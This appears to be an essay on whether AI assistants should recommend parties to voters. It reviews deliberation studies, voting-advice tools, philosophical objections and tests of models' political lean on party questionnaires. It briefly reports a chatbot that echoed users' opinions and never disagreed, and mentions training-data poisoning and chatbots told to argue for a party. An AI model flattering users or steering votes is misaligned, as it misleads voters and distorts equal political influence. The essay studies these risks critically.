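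Tens of millions of voters can't exchange reasons with each other in person. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) reports that deliberative polls, in which a sample of citizens discuss an issue before giving their opinions, rarely have more than a few hundred participants, and that citizens' assemblies usually have 50 to 200. The political theorist Robert Goodin argues that much of deliberation takes place within one person's mind, when someone imagines how a policy looks to the others it affects and argues the matter from their side as well. Anyone can do this before voting, without attending a meeting.

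Imagining other people's views is a poor substitute for talking with them if a voter knows only people like themselves. Partisans systematically overestimate how extreme their opponents are, as Enríquez and colleagues note, so the opponent a voter imagines may be a caricature. An assistant could help by supplying arguments and circumstances that the voter would not have thought of. Although it is not the landlord or the tenant and has nothing to lose from the policy, it can respond to what the voter says, which an imagined opponent cannot do.

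### A conversation about rent

Suppose a voter choosing between three parties tells an assistant that the government should cap rents, and asks which party to vote for. An assistant that followed the deliberative view would first ask why rents matter to her. She might reply that her sister had to leave the city when the landlord raised the rent.

The assistant then gives her the best argument on the other side. A cap would have protected her sister, but it can also lead landlords to sell flats instead of letting them and developers to build fewer, so that someone who moves to the city next year finds nothing to rent. The assistant explains that a cap helps sitting tenants but hurts landlords and people still looking for a flat, while having no cap hurts tenants whose rents rise faster than their wages. It asks which of these outcomes she could defend to the people who lose by it.

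After some thought, she decides she wants rents capped in existing tenancies but not in new buildings. The assistant tells her that Party A would cap all rents, Party B would exempt new buildings, and Party C would build public housing instead of capping rents. It asks how much housing matters to her compared with other issues and leaves the choice to her.

A matching tool would have matched her first answer on this issue to Party A, and that match would have been accurate at the time. By the end of the conversation, she is closer to Party B. This example favours deliberation, since many people would hear the same arguments and keep their first opinion. On the deliberative view, the conversation would still have been worthwhile for them, because they would now hold that opinion for reasons they had tested.

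Developers have built parts of such an assistant. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a system by Karacapilidis and colleagues that checks facts, helps people build arguments and detects contradictions. If the voter in the example had also said that the state should never interfere in private contracts, the system might have helped her by pointing out that a cap on existing tenancies interferes in them.

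### What happened when voters tried it

Zhu, Hartland and colleagues (2025), in *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting*, tested a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that combined discussion with party matching. In the week before Germany's European election of June 2024, 331 German citizens used it and completed a survey. Participants could begin by asking anything about the election. The chatbot then presented ten policy statements one at a time, compared each answer with the positions of parties the participant had selected, and invited further discussion of the issue. It ended by ranking those parties. The researchers also analysed the conversation logs and interviewed ten participants.

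Some interviewees described something close to deliberation within themselves. One said the conversation made them ask "why am I actually for or against it?" Another had read two sides of an argument and wondered which mattered more. But a third said the chatbot had not changed their opinion, only helped them categorise the parties. That interviewee had accepted its recommendations without question until the researchers mentioned possible inaccuracies. Only then did they notice that the chatbot had echoed their opinions and never disagreed.

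Zhu and colleagues report that participants described having their opinions reinforced more often than challenged. They present the chatbot as a catalyst for both "reflection and rationalization", but on the deliberative view these are very different. Reflection may lead someone to another opinion, whereas rationalization gives them reasons for the one they already have, and an assistant that agrees with everybody is good at supplying those reasons.

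Participants gave a median rating of 5 on a 7-point scale when asked whether they had gained more understanding of the political landscape. People without a degree had almost twice the odds of giving a higher rating than people with a master's degree or more, which is encouraging because VAAs mostly attract the well educated. But these ratings are people's own impressions of what they learned, and the study had no comparison group. Some 88% had used Wahl-O-Mat before, so few were new to voting advice. Only 39% answered all ten statements, perhaps because the researchers paid a fixed fee however long people stayed.

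Naomi Kamoen and Christine Liebrecht of Tilburg University have run experiments with comparison groups on a more basic obstacle to deliberation, which is that people often don't understand the statements they are asked to judge. Research cited in *I Need a CAVAA* (Kamoen and Liebrecht, 2022) found that about one VAA statement in five causes comprehension problems, and that users look something up on the web in only 1.4% of these cases. Mostly they guess at the meaning or choose a neutral answer. In an experiment with 229 people, those whose VAA included a chatbot that explained the statements answered more factual questions correctly than users of an ordinary VAA.

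A follow-up study with 180 people compared ways of accessing the explanations. Users consulted more information when the chatbot offered buttons than when they had to type their own questions. An interviewee in the German study said that people who know little about politics don't know what to ask. If an assistant gives the opposing argument only on request, then, voters will seldom see it.

Kamoen and Liebrecht (2026), in *Stimulating deliberative democracy through Voting Advice Applications*, then tested the effect of adding arguments to a VAA. Young voters on laptops used one of three versions. The first had only statements, the second added definitions, the current state of the law and party positions, and the third also summarised the arguments for and against. Users rated the second and third versions as more useful and easier to use than the statements-only version. Those who saw the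 arguments also felt more confident in their ability to take part in politics than those who saw only the statements.

Both enriched versions reduced the share of neutral and no-opinion answers among more politically sophisticated participants. The version without arguments had this effect too, so it can't be attributed to the arguments. The effect did not reappear in a second study, in which people of more varied ages used smartphones and consulted the extra information less. Fewer neutral answers would also be an odd measure of deliberation, because a voter who has just read a strong objection may have good reason to move to neutral.

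Brenneis and Mauve's *ArgVote* matches voters with parties by comparing the reasons they accept as well as their positions. In their example, two parties oppose nuclear power, one because it thinks the plants are dangerous and the other because it thinks nobody can store the waste safely. A voter who thinks the plants are safe is closer to the party that worries about waste, but a tool that compares only positions for or against nuclear power will score the two parties alike.

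Half of its 60 test users saw arguments beside 15 Wahl-O-Mat statements and half did not. On a 5-point scale, users who saw arguments rated the tool 3.40 on average for helping them understand some issues better, compared with 2.33 for the others. But the users who saw arguments were no clearer about how the parties differed, and their top match was less often the party they liked best (37% compared with 50%).

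That last result looks like a failure on the aggregative view, but a deliberative democrat could take it as a good sign if the arguments had loosened people's attachment to a party they supported out of habit. But with 30 people in each group, the gap is about four people. Brenneis and Mauve also suspect that their collection of arguments, taken from the parties' short justifications in Wahl-O-Mat, was incomplete. Their users were mostly young and highly educated, so the gain in understanding may not carry over to other voters.

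### Whether the assistant has to withhold

People who deliberate together recommend things to each other all the time. A friend who says "vote for Party B, because it will get more flats built" is deliberating, and the listener can reply that flats take years to build. Deliberative theory requires people to exchange reasons, which doesn't stop them from also recommending a conclusion.

A recommendation with reasons can even prompt a voter to start weighing the issues. The voter in the rent example might learn that Party B fits what she has said about housing, that it would also raise the retirement age, which she opposes, and that the best case for Party A is its promise to act within a year. She can dispute any of these claims, and the recommendation may change if she gives pensions more weight. A match without reasons gives her much less to dispute. One interviewee in the German trial admitted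 that with Wahl-O-Mat they had "only ever looked at these percentages". An experiment by Germann and others found that VAA advice moves voters' party preferences towards the match.

When the assistant names a party matters more than whether it names one. Once people have a conclusion, they tend to look for evidence that supports it, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. If the assistant had named Party A at the start, the voter might have treated everything after that as a defence of Party A. The deliberative view therefore supports naming the party only after she has faced the best opposing argument, and then giving the case against that party along with the case for it. This is more demanding than a conditional recommendation on the aggregative view, but the assistant still recommends a party.

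Enríquez and colleagues are stricter, writing that AI "should inform and enable choices, not make them". They want it to make information easier to get but leave citizens to weigh it, because people change their minds by weighing it themselves. This argument has some merit, since a voter who expects a recommendation may hurry through the discussion to reach it. But a voter who asks for a recommendation still makes the choice, and the assistant can ask for the voter's reasons before giving one. Enríquez and colleagues rest their position partly on a separate principle of agency and autonomy, which is a better reason to withhold a recommendation than the value of deliberation.

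### Voters who won't spend the time

If reading a manifesto for a few minutes isn't worth one voter's time, as Downs calculated, spending an evening weighing arguments is even less worthwhile. Users in Brenneis and Mauve's study took a median of 17.9 minutes to get through 15 statements with arguments and 6.1 minutes without. At that pace, the 38 statements of a full Wahl-O-Mat would take about 45 minutes instead of 15.

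Instead of deliberating about all 38, a voter could discuss only the two or three issues that matter most to them, which also count most in the match. In ten minutes, about the median length of a session in the German trial, they could spend three or four minutes on each. Some voters do more than that when a tool invites them to. Freelon, Kriplean and colleagues (2011), in *Facilitating Encounters with Political Difference*, studied a website for Washington State's 2010 elections and found that users read, acknowledged and wrote arguments on both sides of policy proposals. But people who seek out such a site are probably keener on argument than most.

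Ten minutes also may not be enough. Enríquez and colleagues think that one or a few rounds of conversation can prompt reflection, but they insist that rushing deliberation prevents the changes of mind that make it valuable. They add that users may prefer validation to challenge. A company that wants people to keep using its assistant has little reason to make it argue with them.

The objection is stronger if the voters who drop out are the ones a recommendation would help most. Atkinson and Saproza tested Gemini and found that following its recommendations would have improved the match between views and vote most among voters with little interest in politics and little formal education. Many of these voters would presumably be the first to leave a long discussion. If the assistant offers only discussion, they would get no help with thinking through their choice or with finding a party that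 matches their views.

It seems better for an assistant to offer discussion first and still give a party match, with its reasons, to anyone who declines. The philosopher Jason Brennan, whose work Anderson and Fossen discuss, argues that people who vote without understanding the issues are reckless, because they may help put a bad government in power. One could infer that their votes aren't worth making more accurate. But most of them will vote whatever the assistant does, and an accurate match would at least tell them what their party stands for.

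### Who chooses the arguments

An assistant that names no party can still push a voter towards one through which objection it presents as the best, how it phrases that objection and whose losses it mentions. If the assistant in the rent example had talked only about landlords who raise rents, the voter would probably have stayed with Party A. This influence is harder to notice than a recommendation. A voter who is told to vote for Party A knows that they are getting advice and can reject it, but they may not realise that the assistant left out an argument for Party B.

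The bias need not be deliberate. Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI* reports that Claude summarized a California ballot measure on campaign finance as giving candidates more funding choices. The reporter, who had covered the subject for years, thought the measure was really about the influence of big money in politics. Both descriptions may be accurate, but they could lead people to vote differently. Enríquez and colleagues warn that minority viewpoints are often missing both from models' training text and from the summaries models write.

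Zhu and colleagues had trouble getting language models to produce consistently conservative arguments, and their participants' reactions fit this. Only about 11% thought the chatbot had favoured some parties, but the odds of perceiving bias rose by 32% with each step to the right on an 11-point political scale, so someone at 8 had about four times the odds of someone at 3. Right-leaning users may have been more suspicious to begin with, so this doesn't prove the chatbot was biased. Even so, the people most likely to need reassurance about the choice of arguments are on the right.

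Matching tools have a similar problem, because somebody has to choose the statements. But their editors publish one list for everybody, and outsiders can check it. An assistant could come closer to this by taking its arguments from a public collection that people with opposing views had helped to write. Gastil (2022), in *Can Voters Trust Each Other*, describes Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, in which a small panel of citizens deliberates on a ballot measure and then gives all voters its key findings and the best arguments on each side. He reports that voters trusted it as a source of information between 2010 and 2018, and proposes an online process that would produce the same kind of statement without a panel.

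A collection for a general election would have to cover dozens of issues, and parties would try to influence it. The assistant would still decide which arguments to raise with which voter. In Brenneis and Mauve's study, users found the version of ArgVote with arguments more cluttered, but the researchers feared that filtering the arguments could make people feel manipulated. Beth Simone Noveck, a professor at Northeastern University, suggested to Marketplace that voters themselves ask the AI to persuade them and to help them question their own views. A voter could ask for the strongest case for each party in turn, knowing that each answer would be one-sided. This works best for people who already suspect they are missing something.

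## The case for leaving the choice to the voter

People may have different reasons for objecting to an AI assistant telling anyone how to vote. They may think the vote would no longer express the citizen's own judgement, which is an argument about authorship. They may fear manipulation, because the voter can't see why the assistant chose a particular party. Or they may worry that if a few companies advise millions of voters, citizens no longer have equal influence over the result. The autonomy-based view draws on all three concerns, but answering one can leave the others unresolved. If a company published exactly how its assistant picks a party, manipulation would be much less of a concern, but a voter who copied the recommendation without thinking would still not have used her own judgement.

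### Whose judgement the vote expresses

Political deference means voting a certain way because someone else says so, without judging the reasons oneself. Philosophers' unease about it comes from a wider debate on moral testimony, meaning another person's word about right and wrong. Few people object to believing an engineer who says a bridge is unsafe. Believing that capital punishment is wrong just because a friend says so seems different, even if the friend is right. Alison Hills argues that this is because such a person may know the answer without understanding it, and so couldn't explain it or work out the next case alone.

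In *What's Wrong With Partisan Deference?*, Woodard distinguishes pure from impure deference. Suppose someone supports a $15 minimum wage because Bernie Sanders does. If they think Sanders has better access to the moral facts, their deference is pure, which many philosophers find suspect. If they think Sanders shares their values but knows more about wages, their deference is impure, because they rely on him only to work out which policy serves those values. Impure deference is much less troubling, though Woodard thinks the difference may be one of degree.

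A further objection applies specifically to elections. *Political testimony* (van Wietmarschen, 2019) argues that taking someone's word on the very question on the ballot conflicts with two democratic values, mutual justifiability and equal opportunity for political influence, although relying on experts in general does not. A voter who asks an assistant how a rent cap would affect house building is relying on it as she would on an expert. But if she asks which party to vote for and simply obeys, she has no reasons to give a landlord who asks why she voted that way. Van Wietmarschen concludes that citizens have a reason to rely on their own judgement when they vote, though other considerations can outweigh it.

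How much authorship matters depends on what a vote is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Rationality of Voting* contrasts instrumental theories, in which people vote to affect the outcome, with the expressive theory, in which they vote to express themselves and their loyalty to groups or ideas. A copied vote affects the outcome as much as any other but expresses very little, so the authorship argument will appeal most to people who accept something like the expressive theory.

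In *Political Deference, Cognitive Disability, and Voting Advice*, Mraz applies these ideas to VAAs. Users defer to the tool on which issues should decide their vote and on which party to support given their convictions on those issues. Mraz accepts both kinds of deference within limits. The expertise behind a VAA is incomplete and open to reasonable dispute, so users should treat its result as one reason among others, perhaps a strong one. They should not treat it as what the philosopher Joseph Raz calls a pre-emptive authority, whose verdict replaces a person's other reasons the way an arbitrator's ruling does for two people who have agreed to accept it.

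Suppose a voter leans towards Party A because of its climate policy, and an assistant recommends Party B as the closer match overall. If she takes this as advice, she will ask herself whether pensions, on which B is closer, matter to her as much as the assistant assumed, and she may still choose A. If she takes it as an authority, she stops thinking and votes for B. The assistant's message could be identical in both cases, so the objection about authorship applies only to recommendations that encourage the voter to stop weighing the issues, such as a party name with no reasons attached. Timing probably matters too. AlgoSoc points out that many people turn to voting tools only days before an election, when they have little time to reflect.

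Mraz's paper is mainly about voters with cognitive disabilities. A voting advice application (VAA) could help some of them understand their own convictions better, and it might help more of them to vote. But Mraz objects to the use of VAAs by voters who cannot treat the result as mere advice. An AI assistant talking to millions of strangers cannot reliably tell which of them can treat its recommendation that way.

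In *Epistemic Perspectives on Democratic Participation, Freedom and Empowerment*, Ahissar examines how voters form their opinions. She uses "epistemic autonomy" for control over how one uses information to form opinions, and argues that many people online have less of it than they seem to. Nearly everything is available to them, but they can take in only so much, so she treats attention as a budget. An opposing article is a real option only if the voter has the energy to read it along with everything else. It also takes more effort to read after a run of articles on the other side.

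In Ahissar's account, voters should decide for themselves what information is relevant, provided that they know what else they might consider and can still take in opposing views. She imagines a voter who thinks that abortion policy depends entirely on foetal development, and who has never considered that many women have illegal abortions where legal ones are unavailable. Once the voter learns this, she may find it highly relevant. By this standard, an assistant should show voters what the election is about before it asks what matters to them and uses their answers to find a match.

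Ahissar writes about what states may do to voters' information, not about assistants, but her account is compatible with a recommendation once those conditions hold. She denies that autonomy means self-sufficiency. In one of her examples of empowerment, a group with shared interests holds its own vote before the real one, and every member then votes with the group's majority.

The authorship argument is therefore much stronger against unconditional recommendations than against conditional ones. In an unconditional recommendation, the assistant supplies the values as well as the calculation, so following it is pure deference. A conditional recommendation starts from values the voter supplied, which makes it more like the calculator in Woodard's example.

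### Advice the voter cannot check

Manipulation bypasses a person's judgement instead of giving them something to judge. If an assistant cannot show how it reached its answer, it is hard to tell whether it is manipulating the voter. Its advice might come from the voter's answers, a slant in the training data, or an instruction the company recently added. Repeating the question may not help, because Liberties, a European civil liberties group, got different party percentages from identical prompts around Hungary's election.

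Some people might want to interfere with the voting advice that assistants give. Erikson mentions advertisers, whose sponsored political content could appear in answers, and owners who favour a party. She adds that hostile actors could plant misleading text in training data, and that the US government could pressure the American companies behind many popular assistants, which leaves other countries with little control over a growing source of political guidance. She also cites an experiment in which chatbots told to argue for a party changed how some people planned to vote.

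A voter usually knows what a friend wants and has been wrong about before, and can use that to judge the friend's advice without seeing inside the friend's head. The Californians Lupia studied similarly knew what insurers wanted. It is harder to tell whose interests an assistant's advice might serve, and a company can change the model without telling anyone.

A conditional recommendation gives the voter more to check than an unconditional one does. If an assistant lists her five stated opinions beside each party's positions on those issues, she can look up the positions and redo the comparison herself, though she still won't see which issues the assistant left out. An unconditional recommendation gives her no comparison to redo. The worry about manipulation is therefore a good reason to reject unconditional recommendations and conditional ones that don't show the comparison, but a weaker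 reason to reject a match she can reconstruct.

### One adviser with millions of voters

Some invented numbers show why the scale of the advice matters. Suppose 50 million people vote, 10% of them take an assistant's advice, and the advice wrongly moves 4% of those people, all in the same direction:

$$50{,}000{,}000 \times 0.10 \times 0.04 = 200{,}000$$

In a two-party contest, each of these votes moves from one party to the other, so the gap between them changes by 400,000 votes, or 0.8 percentage points. The 10% happens to match the share likely to ask an AI tool in AlgoSoc's Dutch survey. With the 3% from Pew's American survey, the advice would move 60,000 votes. The 4% has no comparable data behind it. The true figure could be far lower, and real assistants' errors may not all favour the same party.

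If 200,000 different friends had misled the same 200,000 people, about half of the errors would have favoured each party, with a typical imbalance of about 450 votes (the square root of 200,000). Lazar and Manuali (2024) make this point about summaries of public consultations in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*. Human summarisers are biased too, but each can handle only limited material, so their biases tend to cancel out. A single model can repeat the same bias across a vast number of cases. People can also hold a human summariser to account. Lazar and Manuali therefore expect a higher standard from the machine, and voting advice seems to require a standard at least as high.

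Competition between companies would help, but only up to a point. If users were split equally among five assistants, and each wrongly moved 40,000 votes in a direction independent of the others, a net 75,000 votes would still move one way on average. The directions may well be related, because companies train their models on much of the same text. Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* reports that AI models told left-wing voters in Japan to vote for the Communist Party.

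A company that could shift 200,000 votes by changing its model would also have a power that no ordinary citizen has, even if the company never used it. Some political philosophers use the word "domination" for living under a power that someone else could use at will, and Woodard lists freedom from domination among the values that pure political deference may threaten.

Conditional recommendations can also undermine equal influence. An assistant that gets one party's pension policy wrong will misdirect users across the country who care about pensions. The damage depends on how often such errors occur, which researchers can measure. But with an unconditional recommendation, the influence comes entirely from the company or its model, whether or not anyone would call the choice an error.

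### Formal decisions and informal talk

Lazar and Manuali distinguish the formal public sphere, where institutions debate and make official decisions, from the informal public sphere, where citizens talk, look for information and form opinions. This distinction might show where assistants belong. They would keep language models well away from formal decisions but think the models could improve informal discussion, for instance by helping people find and understand information.

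Their reason is that people with opposing interests can live together only if the losing side has grounds to accept the result, so the procedure has to be fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge. A majority vote meets all of these conditions. If a language model reads everyone's opinions and writes the statement that supposedly represents them best, nobody can rerun the procedure, and the losers can't rule out tampering.

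Lazar and Manuali don't discuss voting advice. It resembles their example of informal deliberation, a pub conversation on the night before an election, and officials still count the ballots in the usual way whatever an assistant has recommended. But it can also resemble projects they criticise, in which a model predicts a citizen's views on new proposals from survey answers and then stands in for that citizen in a collective decision. These projects treat preferences as fixed, and citizens lose the chance to change their minds by dealing with people who disagree. A voter who types five opinions into an assistant and copies the party it names onto the ballot has done something very similar, except that she could still have changed her mind in the polling booth.

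Lazar and Manuali admit there is no sharp line between the two spheres. A recommendation seems to belong on the informal side as long as the voter weighs it, and to move towards the formal side as more people copy it without thinking. This is close to Mraz's condition, but it also takes into account how many people copy the recommendation. One pub conversation gives the losing party no reason to doubt an election, but if a faulty assistant had misdirected 200,000 voters, the losers would have a serious complaint even if every vote had been counted correctly.

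### Voters who already follow somebody

Citizens take cues on how to vote from unions, newspapers and friends, and hardly anyone thinks this makes their votes worthless. Woodard sets out the usual defence of such deference. Nobody can investigate every political issue, and suspending judgement leaves the decision to others, so people have to defer to someone. Brinkmann's *In Defence of Non-Ideal Political Deference* (2020) argues further that most deference in real politics is impure, that difficult political problems call for a division of labour, and that showing solidarity with people who share one's identity or interests has value.

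This is a good reply to the authorship argument. If a union member may follow the union because it shares her values, it is hard to see why she may not follow an assistant that has asked about her values and matched them to a party. Following the assistant may even be easier to defend than following a party. Woodard objects to following one's party because partisans often get their values from it. She cites Matthew Levendusky's finding that, among people whose position on an issue did not match their party's, 53% of the changes brought the position into line with the party and only 28% went the other way. A conditional recommendation at least starts from what the voter says she wants, although if her party taught her to want it, the match will lead her back to that party.

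Voters cannot defend following an assistant as an act of solidarity, because it belongs to no group and has nothing to gain or lose from the result. Lepoutre's *Democratic Group Cognition* argues that judging politics through one's group need not be fatal to democracy. That may be right, but it is a better defence of following a union's advice than a chatbot's.

The reply does less to answer the concern about equal influence. Unions, newspapers and friends disagree with each other, and their mistakes point in different directions. A mass-circulation newspaper is most like an assistant because it can also move many votes at once. But its readers generally know its politics, and it prints one endorsement that its rivals can attack the next morning. An assistant gives its advice in millions of private conversations that all differ slightly. Equal influence therefore remains an objection to both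 kinds of recommendation. Much of the worry about manipulation also remains, because voters usually know what a union wants but may not know whose interests an assistant serves.

### Refusing an adult's request

Paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good. If a competent adult asks which party fits her views, and an assistant refuses in order to protect her autonomy, she can fairly call that paternalistic, because the company has overridden her choice of how to make up her mind. The paternalism is mild, since she can still open Wahl-O-Mat or ask a friend. But in a county race with no voting questionnaire, she may have no good alternative. Erikson makes a similar complaint about Brazil, whose electoral court banned chatbot voting advice in March 2026. Erikson accepts that the risks call for regulation but thinks a ban gives up a tool that can adapt to each voter's knowledge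 and interest.

Ahissar's work gives the charge some support. She opposes schemes that press voters to learn a set list of facts, because they push people down a path that somebody else has chosen. An assistant that answers every request for a recommendation with a policy comparison does this on a small scale. But Ahissar would restrict long runs of one-sided information that leave people unable to take in opposing views, in the spirit of John Stuart Mill's view that freedom doesn't include the freedom to give up one's freedom. A single recommendation hardly does that, though consulting only the same assistant at every election for twenty years might.

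So the authorship argument can't justify refusing a conditional recommendation to someone who wants one, though it can still shape how the assistant gives it. The objection about manipulation still applies, because a person who asks for advice hasn't agreed to hidden steering, but the natural remedy is disclosure rather than refusal. Investors who ask for a recommendation, for example, have no reason to feel patronised when the law makes their adviser disclose a commission.

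The charge of paternalism does not apply to the argument from equal influence, which is about protecting other citizens, much as limits on campaign donations protect people other than the donor. A voter could still object that a ban deprives her of too much. That objection would be reasonable if the ban covered accurate conditional advice, but she would lose very little if it covered only unconditional recommendations.

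### Deference for the sake of good outcomes

On the epistemic view of democracy, elections are valuable at least partly because they tend to produce good decisions. Someone who holds this view may welcome political deference if it makes voters better informed. Peter argues in *Political deference* that citizens are sometimes even required, rationally and morally, to defer to the political judgement of others.

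Jason Brennan thinks many voters know too little to vote well, and he has proposed several remedies. In the versions Ahissar describes, the state would publish about 200 basic political questions and test people on around 50. It could pay those who pass or deny a vote to those who fail. Or it could let everyone vote but replace their choices with an estimate of what people like them would want if they were better informed. An assistant that improved people's votes on request would serve some of the same purpose without taking a vote from anyone, so Brennan's reasoning seems to favour recommendations if they are good.

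The authorship argument fails if only the outcome matters, but few epistemic democrats hold that view. *The Suspension Problem for Epistemic Democracy* (2023) discusses a "deference problem" for epistemic theories and argues that the demands they place on citizens conflict with self-government. David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008) offers a way to reconcile epistemic democracy with self-government. Estlund thinks that democracy's authority depends partly on its tendency to get things right, but he denies that knowing best gives anyone the right to rule, because other people can reasonably dispute who knows best. This would rule out requiring citizens to follow an assistant's recommendation, but not giving them one they can ignore.

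Equal influence remains a difficulty even for people who care only about outcomes. The mathematics comes from Condorcet's jury theorem, which concerns a choice between two options, one of them correct. If an odd number *n* of voters each have a probability *p* of choosing correctly, and their errors are independent, the probability that the majority is right is

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

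The formula adds up the chances of every result in which more than half of the voters are right. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

Suppose 21 of the 101 voters now follow one assistant that is right 80% of the time. Each of the 21 votes correctly more often than before, but the majority is now right only about 86% of the time. When the assistant is wrong, all 21 are wrong together, and at least 51 of the other 80 must vote correctly to outvote the rest, which happens less than a third of the time. The assistant would have to be right about 97% of the time for the group to do as well as it did without advice.

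Real voters share news sources and prejudices, so they are never this independent, and the loss would be smaller. Estlund also argued, in a 1994 paper on opinion leaders, that voters can follow others without losing the independence the theorem requires. If they follow many different leaders, for example, the errors can still offset each other. This is much less likely when millions of people ask the same few assistants.

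The theorem also assumes that one answer is correct for everybody. Ahissar calls this a universal truth, such as whether an accused person is guilty. A relative truth depends on each voter's interests, values or goals. If elections are about relative truths, an assistant that recommends the same party to everyone will be wrong for many voters, and only a conditional recommendation can improve the vote. Shared errors about the parties' positions would still matter, but a sufficiently accurate assistant could help more voters than it misled.

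An unconditional recommendation makes sense only if there is a universal truth about which party should win and the assistant very likely knows it. To show that an assistant was right 97% of the time, someone would need a list of the parties that deserved to win past elections, and voters would disagree about that list for the same reasons they disagreed at the polls.

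## How language models fill in party-matching questionnaires

Researchers can find out which parties a language model's answers resemble by giving it the statements from a VAA and comparing its responses with those of the parties, as Wahl-O-Mat does for a voter.

Researchers use the statements in party-matching questionnaires for three tests. In an own-answer test, the model agrees or disagrees with each statement, and researchers calculate how closely its answers match each party's. In a party-position test, the model states how a particular party answered. In an identity test, the prompt describes the user, for example as a conservative politician, and researchers check whether the model's answers move towards that person's party. Only the party-position test has right and wrong answers, and the model doesn't recommend a party in any of the tests.

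### Getting a model to answer

Many models decline to give political opinions, so researchers have to push them to answer. Rettenberger and colleagues told each model that it was an honest bot that gives its opinion on political statements, and asked for yes, neutral or no without explanation. They also put "My opinion in one word" after the marker that ends the user's message, so that the model would continue as if it had started the answer itself. Dormuth, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools*, sometimes had to ask ChatGPT to behave like a human. They told DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, to act as a voter, because otherwise it replied that an AI cannot give personal opinions. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2024), in *GermanPartiesQA*, instructed models to answer every prompt and counted refusals as neutral.

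Counting refusals as neutral makes a model look more balanced, because a neutral answer earns half the points with any party that takes a side. Suppose a model would agree with Party A on 34 of 38 statements and with Party B on 8, and both parties always take a side. Its scores are 89% with A and 21% with B. If it refuses to answer half of the statements on which it would agree with each party and half of those on which it would disagree, the scores become 70% and 36%, and the gap between them halves.

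A model can also give different answers to the same prompt. Rettenberger and colleagues asked each question once, Dormuth and colleagues five times, and Batzner and colleagues ten times. Over Dormuth and colleagues' five runs, the agreement between OpenAI's GPT-4o and the conservative CDU had a standard deviation of 10.2 percentage points, so a single run could have given a misleading figure. The scores in *GermanPartiesQA* varied by less than 1.4 points, partly because each was an average over 418 statements instead of 38.

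The language of the prompt also affects the answers. In Rettenberger and colleagues' test, Meta's small model Llama 2 7B agreed or disagreed with most statements in German but gave neutral answers to almost all of them in English. A small model from the French company Mistral never disagreed with a statement in English. Such a model will tend to match the parties that agree most often, whatever the statements are about. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) notes that this tendency to agree, known as acquiescence bias, can distort multiple-choice tests of language models.

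### The German results

In all the own-answer tests on German statements, models agreed most with the Greens, the Left Party and the Social Democrats (SPD), and least with the far-right AfD. The table gives some of the scores, all from German prompts or German statements.

| Model | Source of the statements | Greens | Left Party | AfD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 European election | 88.2% | 78.9% | 21.1% |
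| DeepSeek V3 | 2025 federal election | 84.8% | 77.5% | 25.4% |
| GPT-4o | 2025 federal election | 79.6% | 80.7% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4o | 11 elections, 2021–2023 | 73.5% | 67.3% | 36.7% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 11 elections, 2021–2023 | 64.7% | 61.0% | 41.8% |

The 2024 European figures come from Rettenberger and colleagues, who tested five models that anyone can download. Llama 3 70B was the most decisive and never answered neutral. Dormuth and colleagues tested GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models in February 2025, shortly before the federal election. On average, the three models agreed 79% with the Greens, 77% with the SPD and 76% with the Left Party, but only 47% with the CDU and 28% with the AfD.

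Batzner and colleagues tested six commercial models in May 2024 and found a weaker lean. GPT-4o was in both studies, and its agreement with the AfD differed by almost ten points between them. The statements, the prompts and the treatment of refusals all differed, so it is hard to tell which caused the gap. A figure such as "27% agreement with the AfD" therefore describes how a model answered under one particular test.

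Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, looked at whether the lean grows with a model's size, which is the number of parameters, or adjustable values, that it learns in training. They used the 2025 federal statements and reduced each model's answers to one number. They shared out imaginary seats in parliament according to how well the model matched each party, then calculated the average position of those seats:

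$$\theta = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i\, n_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{5} n_i}$$

Here *n*ᵢ is a party's number of imaginary seats and *p*ᵢ is its place in the real chamber: −1 for the Left Party, −0.5 for the SPD, 0 for the Greens, 0.5 for the CDU/CSU and 1 for the AfD. A model that matched all five parties equally well would score zero. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged 9% to the left of zero, those with 32 billion averaged 14%, and the largest averaged 22%. For comparison, the average scores from Dormuth and colleagues' three models give about 20%.

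Bigger models were further left even within Meta's Llama family, which is better evidence than a comparison between companies. But the study covered only a handful of models, and its formula is crude. It places the Greens at the exact centre because of where they sit, so agreeing with them, as these models tend to, does not count as leaning left.

### Newer models and real ballots

All of these models are now out of date. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) ran an own-answer test on 66 models between January 2025 and March 2026, using 67 questions from the Swiss application Smartvote, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss National Council. All the models clustered to the left of the parliament's centre. Leading models from different families agreed with each other more than politicians within one party did (92.3% compared with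 88.6%). It made no difference which country a model came from or whether people could download it. Barmettler also cites research by Peng and colleagues that found no effect of model size, so the link between larger models and left-leaning answers may not hold for newer models.

Barmettler then asked nine leading models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, to vote yes or no on 48 Swiss referendums after reading a short official summary of each proposal. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the questions in German, which left eight models to compare with the parties' official voting recommendations. A model's position on the Smartvote questionnaire did not predict how it voted on the referendums. On Smartvote, the models had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte, but on the referendums they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more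 than with the Social Democrats.

One explanation is that models are more likely to reject change when given a specific proposal. Left-wing parties recommend yes more often, so a model that rejects most proposals moves away from them whatever its politics. Grok voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral's model on 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. But none of the other six models differed significantly from an even split between yes and no, so a general tendency to vote no cannot explain their shift. The change from four answer options to two may also have affected the size of the shift.

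The lean sometimes persists when models are asked about real decisions. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) reports that models matched right-wing parties less well than left and centre-left ones on questions drawn from votes in parliament. It seems safest to conclude that the lean on questionnaires has lasted into 2026, but that it is weak evidence of how the same model will judge a particular bill.

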